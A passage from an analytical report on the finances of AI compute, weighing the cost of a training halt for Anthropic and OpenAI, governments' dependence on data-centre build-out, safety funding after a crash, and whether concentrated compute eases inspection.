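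In the table's scenario, the halt begins in October 2026, when Anthropic's published payment schedule starts, and revenue is $17.0 billion a quarter. From then on, revenue grows 10% a quarter, and Anthropic can spend 60% of it on the $451.6 billion of commitments due by the end of 2030.

| Revenue during the halt | Revenue in those six months | Revenue to end of 2030 | Shortfall on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
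| Grows 10% a quarter | $39 billion | $758 billion | None |
| Stays level | $34 billion | $628 billion | $75 billion |
| Falls 10% a quarter | $29 billion | $510 billion | $145 billion |

In the worst case, the shortfall would use up almost all of Anthropic's $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit. A halt is much riskier for a company if its customers can switch to a competitor that is still training, so compute commitments give it a strong reason to insist that others halt too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

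The idle chips would reduce the cost. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, and chips freed from research could replace much of it. Over six months that might save up to $10 billion. Anthropic can also leave its $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, which would save $3.75 billion over the rest of the halt. (The two savings may overlap.)

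Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes compute as a possible limit on Anthropic's sales, so the chips could also be used to serve more customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for serving customers. At that rate, it could recover the cost of all its research compute by selling the use of 15% of it. The actual share would be higher, because selling more would lower prices and cloud companies keep part of the revenue.

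A halt would be harder for OpenAI to afford. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. At third-quarter 2026 rates, OpenAI would take in $20 billion over six months and make an adjusted operating loss of about $22 billion. Investors cover such losses because they expect better models, so OpenAI could lose its funding if it halted, even if it kept every customer.

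Anthropic's investors are also paying for future models. Mowshowitz says the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that the filing warns Anthropic would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. Yet in his November essay, Amodei asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives them some freedom to accept lower profits, but it doesn't specify how much lower.

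The 2026 pauses could provide the first real data on these costs. Any lost sales would appear months later, when the next model was late. If OpenAI and Anthropic published how many customers then left, and which competitors they switched to, outsiders could tell which row of the table was most accurate.

### Governments that depend on the build-out

A government that relies on data centres for growth, or for an advantage over China, has more to lose by restricting AI companies, so it may regulate their models less. AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that ordinary savers are exposed to a downturn. That exposure gives politicians another reason to avoid anything that might cause one.

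So far there is little evidence that this has happened. Ohio has made data centres pay more of their electricity costs, and Texas briefly stopped approving their gas plants, but those decisions concern power supplies, not model safety. The White House promoted Stargate and later issued an accord. According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access. Although such steps are easier to advocate than to enforce, the accord counts against the argument.

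A better test would be to compare how US state legislators voted on AI safety bills before and after a company announced a large site in their district, using legislators from similar districts without a site as a control. If support fell only where companies planned to build, dependence on the build-out would be a likely cause.

### Safety after a crash

Fixed payments make other spending more vulnerable when revenue falls. Anthropic's adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $14.5 billion, including almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure. If revenue fell 30% and compute costs didn't change, Anthropic would have to cut its other costs from about $4.5 billion to $1.9 billion to break even. Safety teams would be an obvious target because most of their work doesn't bring in revenue directly. Anthropic could use its cash to protect them for a while, and a company that expected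 lawsuits or new regulation might cut other teams first.

Safety work can also go short of resources during a boom. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. To show whether a crash made such shortfalls worse, companies would need to publish the share of staff and compute that safety research received each quarter, using the same definition of safety research before and after the crash.

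A crash could also help less careful developers by making compute cheaper. If rental prices halved, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost perhaps $470 million instead of $940 million. But those developers would probably also raise less money from investors, and they would still need skilled researchers. If a large cloud company failed, the best evidence on whether this risk is real would be a list of who took over its chips, what they paid and what safety policies they had.

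### How more compute could improve safety

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites and utilities. If a few companies do most of the leading AI training at such sites, governments have fewer places to inspect.

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A company could secretly train a model at a site that is supposed to only serve customers. AI Futures Project therefore proposes giving auditors extensive access inside the companies. To test whether outside observation is enough, a developer could switch a large site between training and serving customers at random times while inspectors try to identify each switch from power and network data alone.

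Safety researchers also need compute for experiments and for running AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Whether a larger supply helps them depends on how much of it they get, as OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research shows.

A careful developer that built too little computing capacity might also lose its influence over other developers. Amodei argues that competitors copy a leading company's safety practices, partly because they want to hire the same people. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in it. Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself.

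Amodei supports his case for staying in the lead mostly with his own experience. The case would be stronger if rivals adopted embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic, without any government requiring it, and if they copied smaller companies' safety practices much less often.
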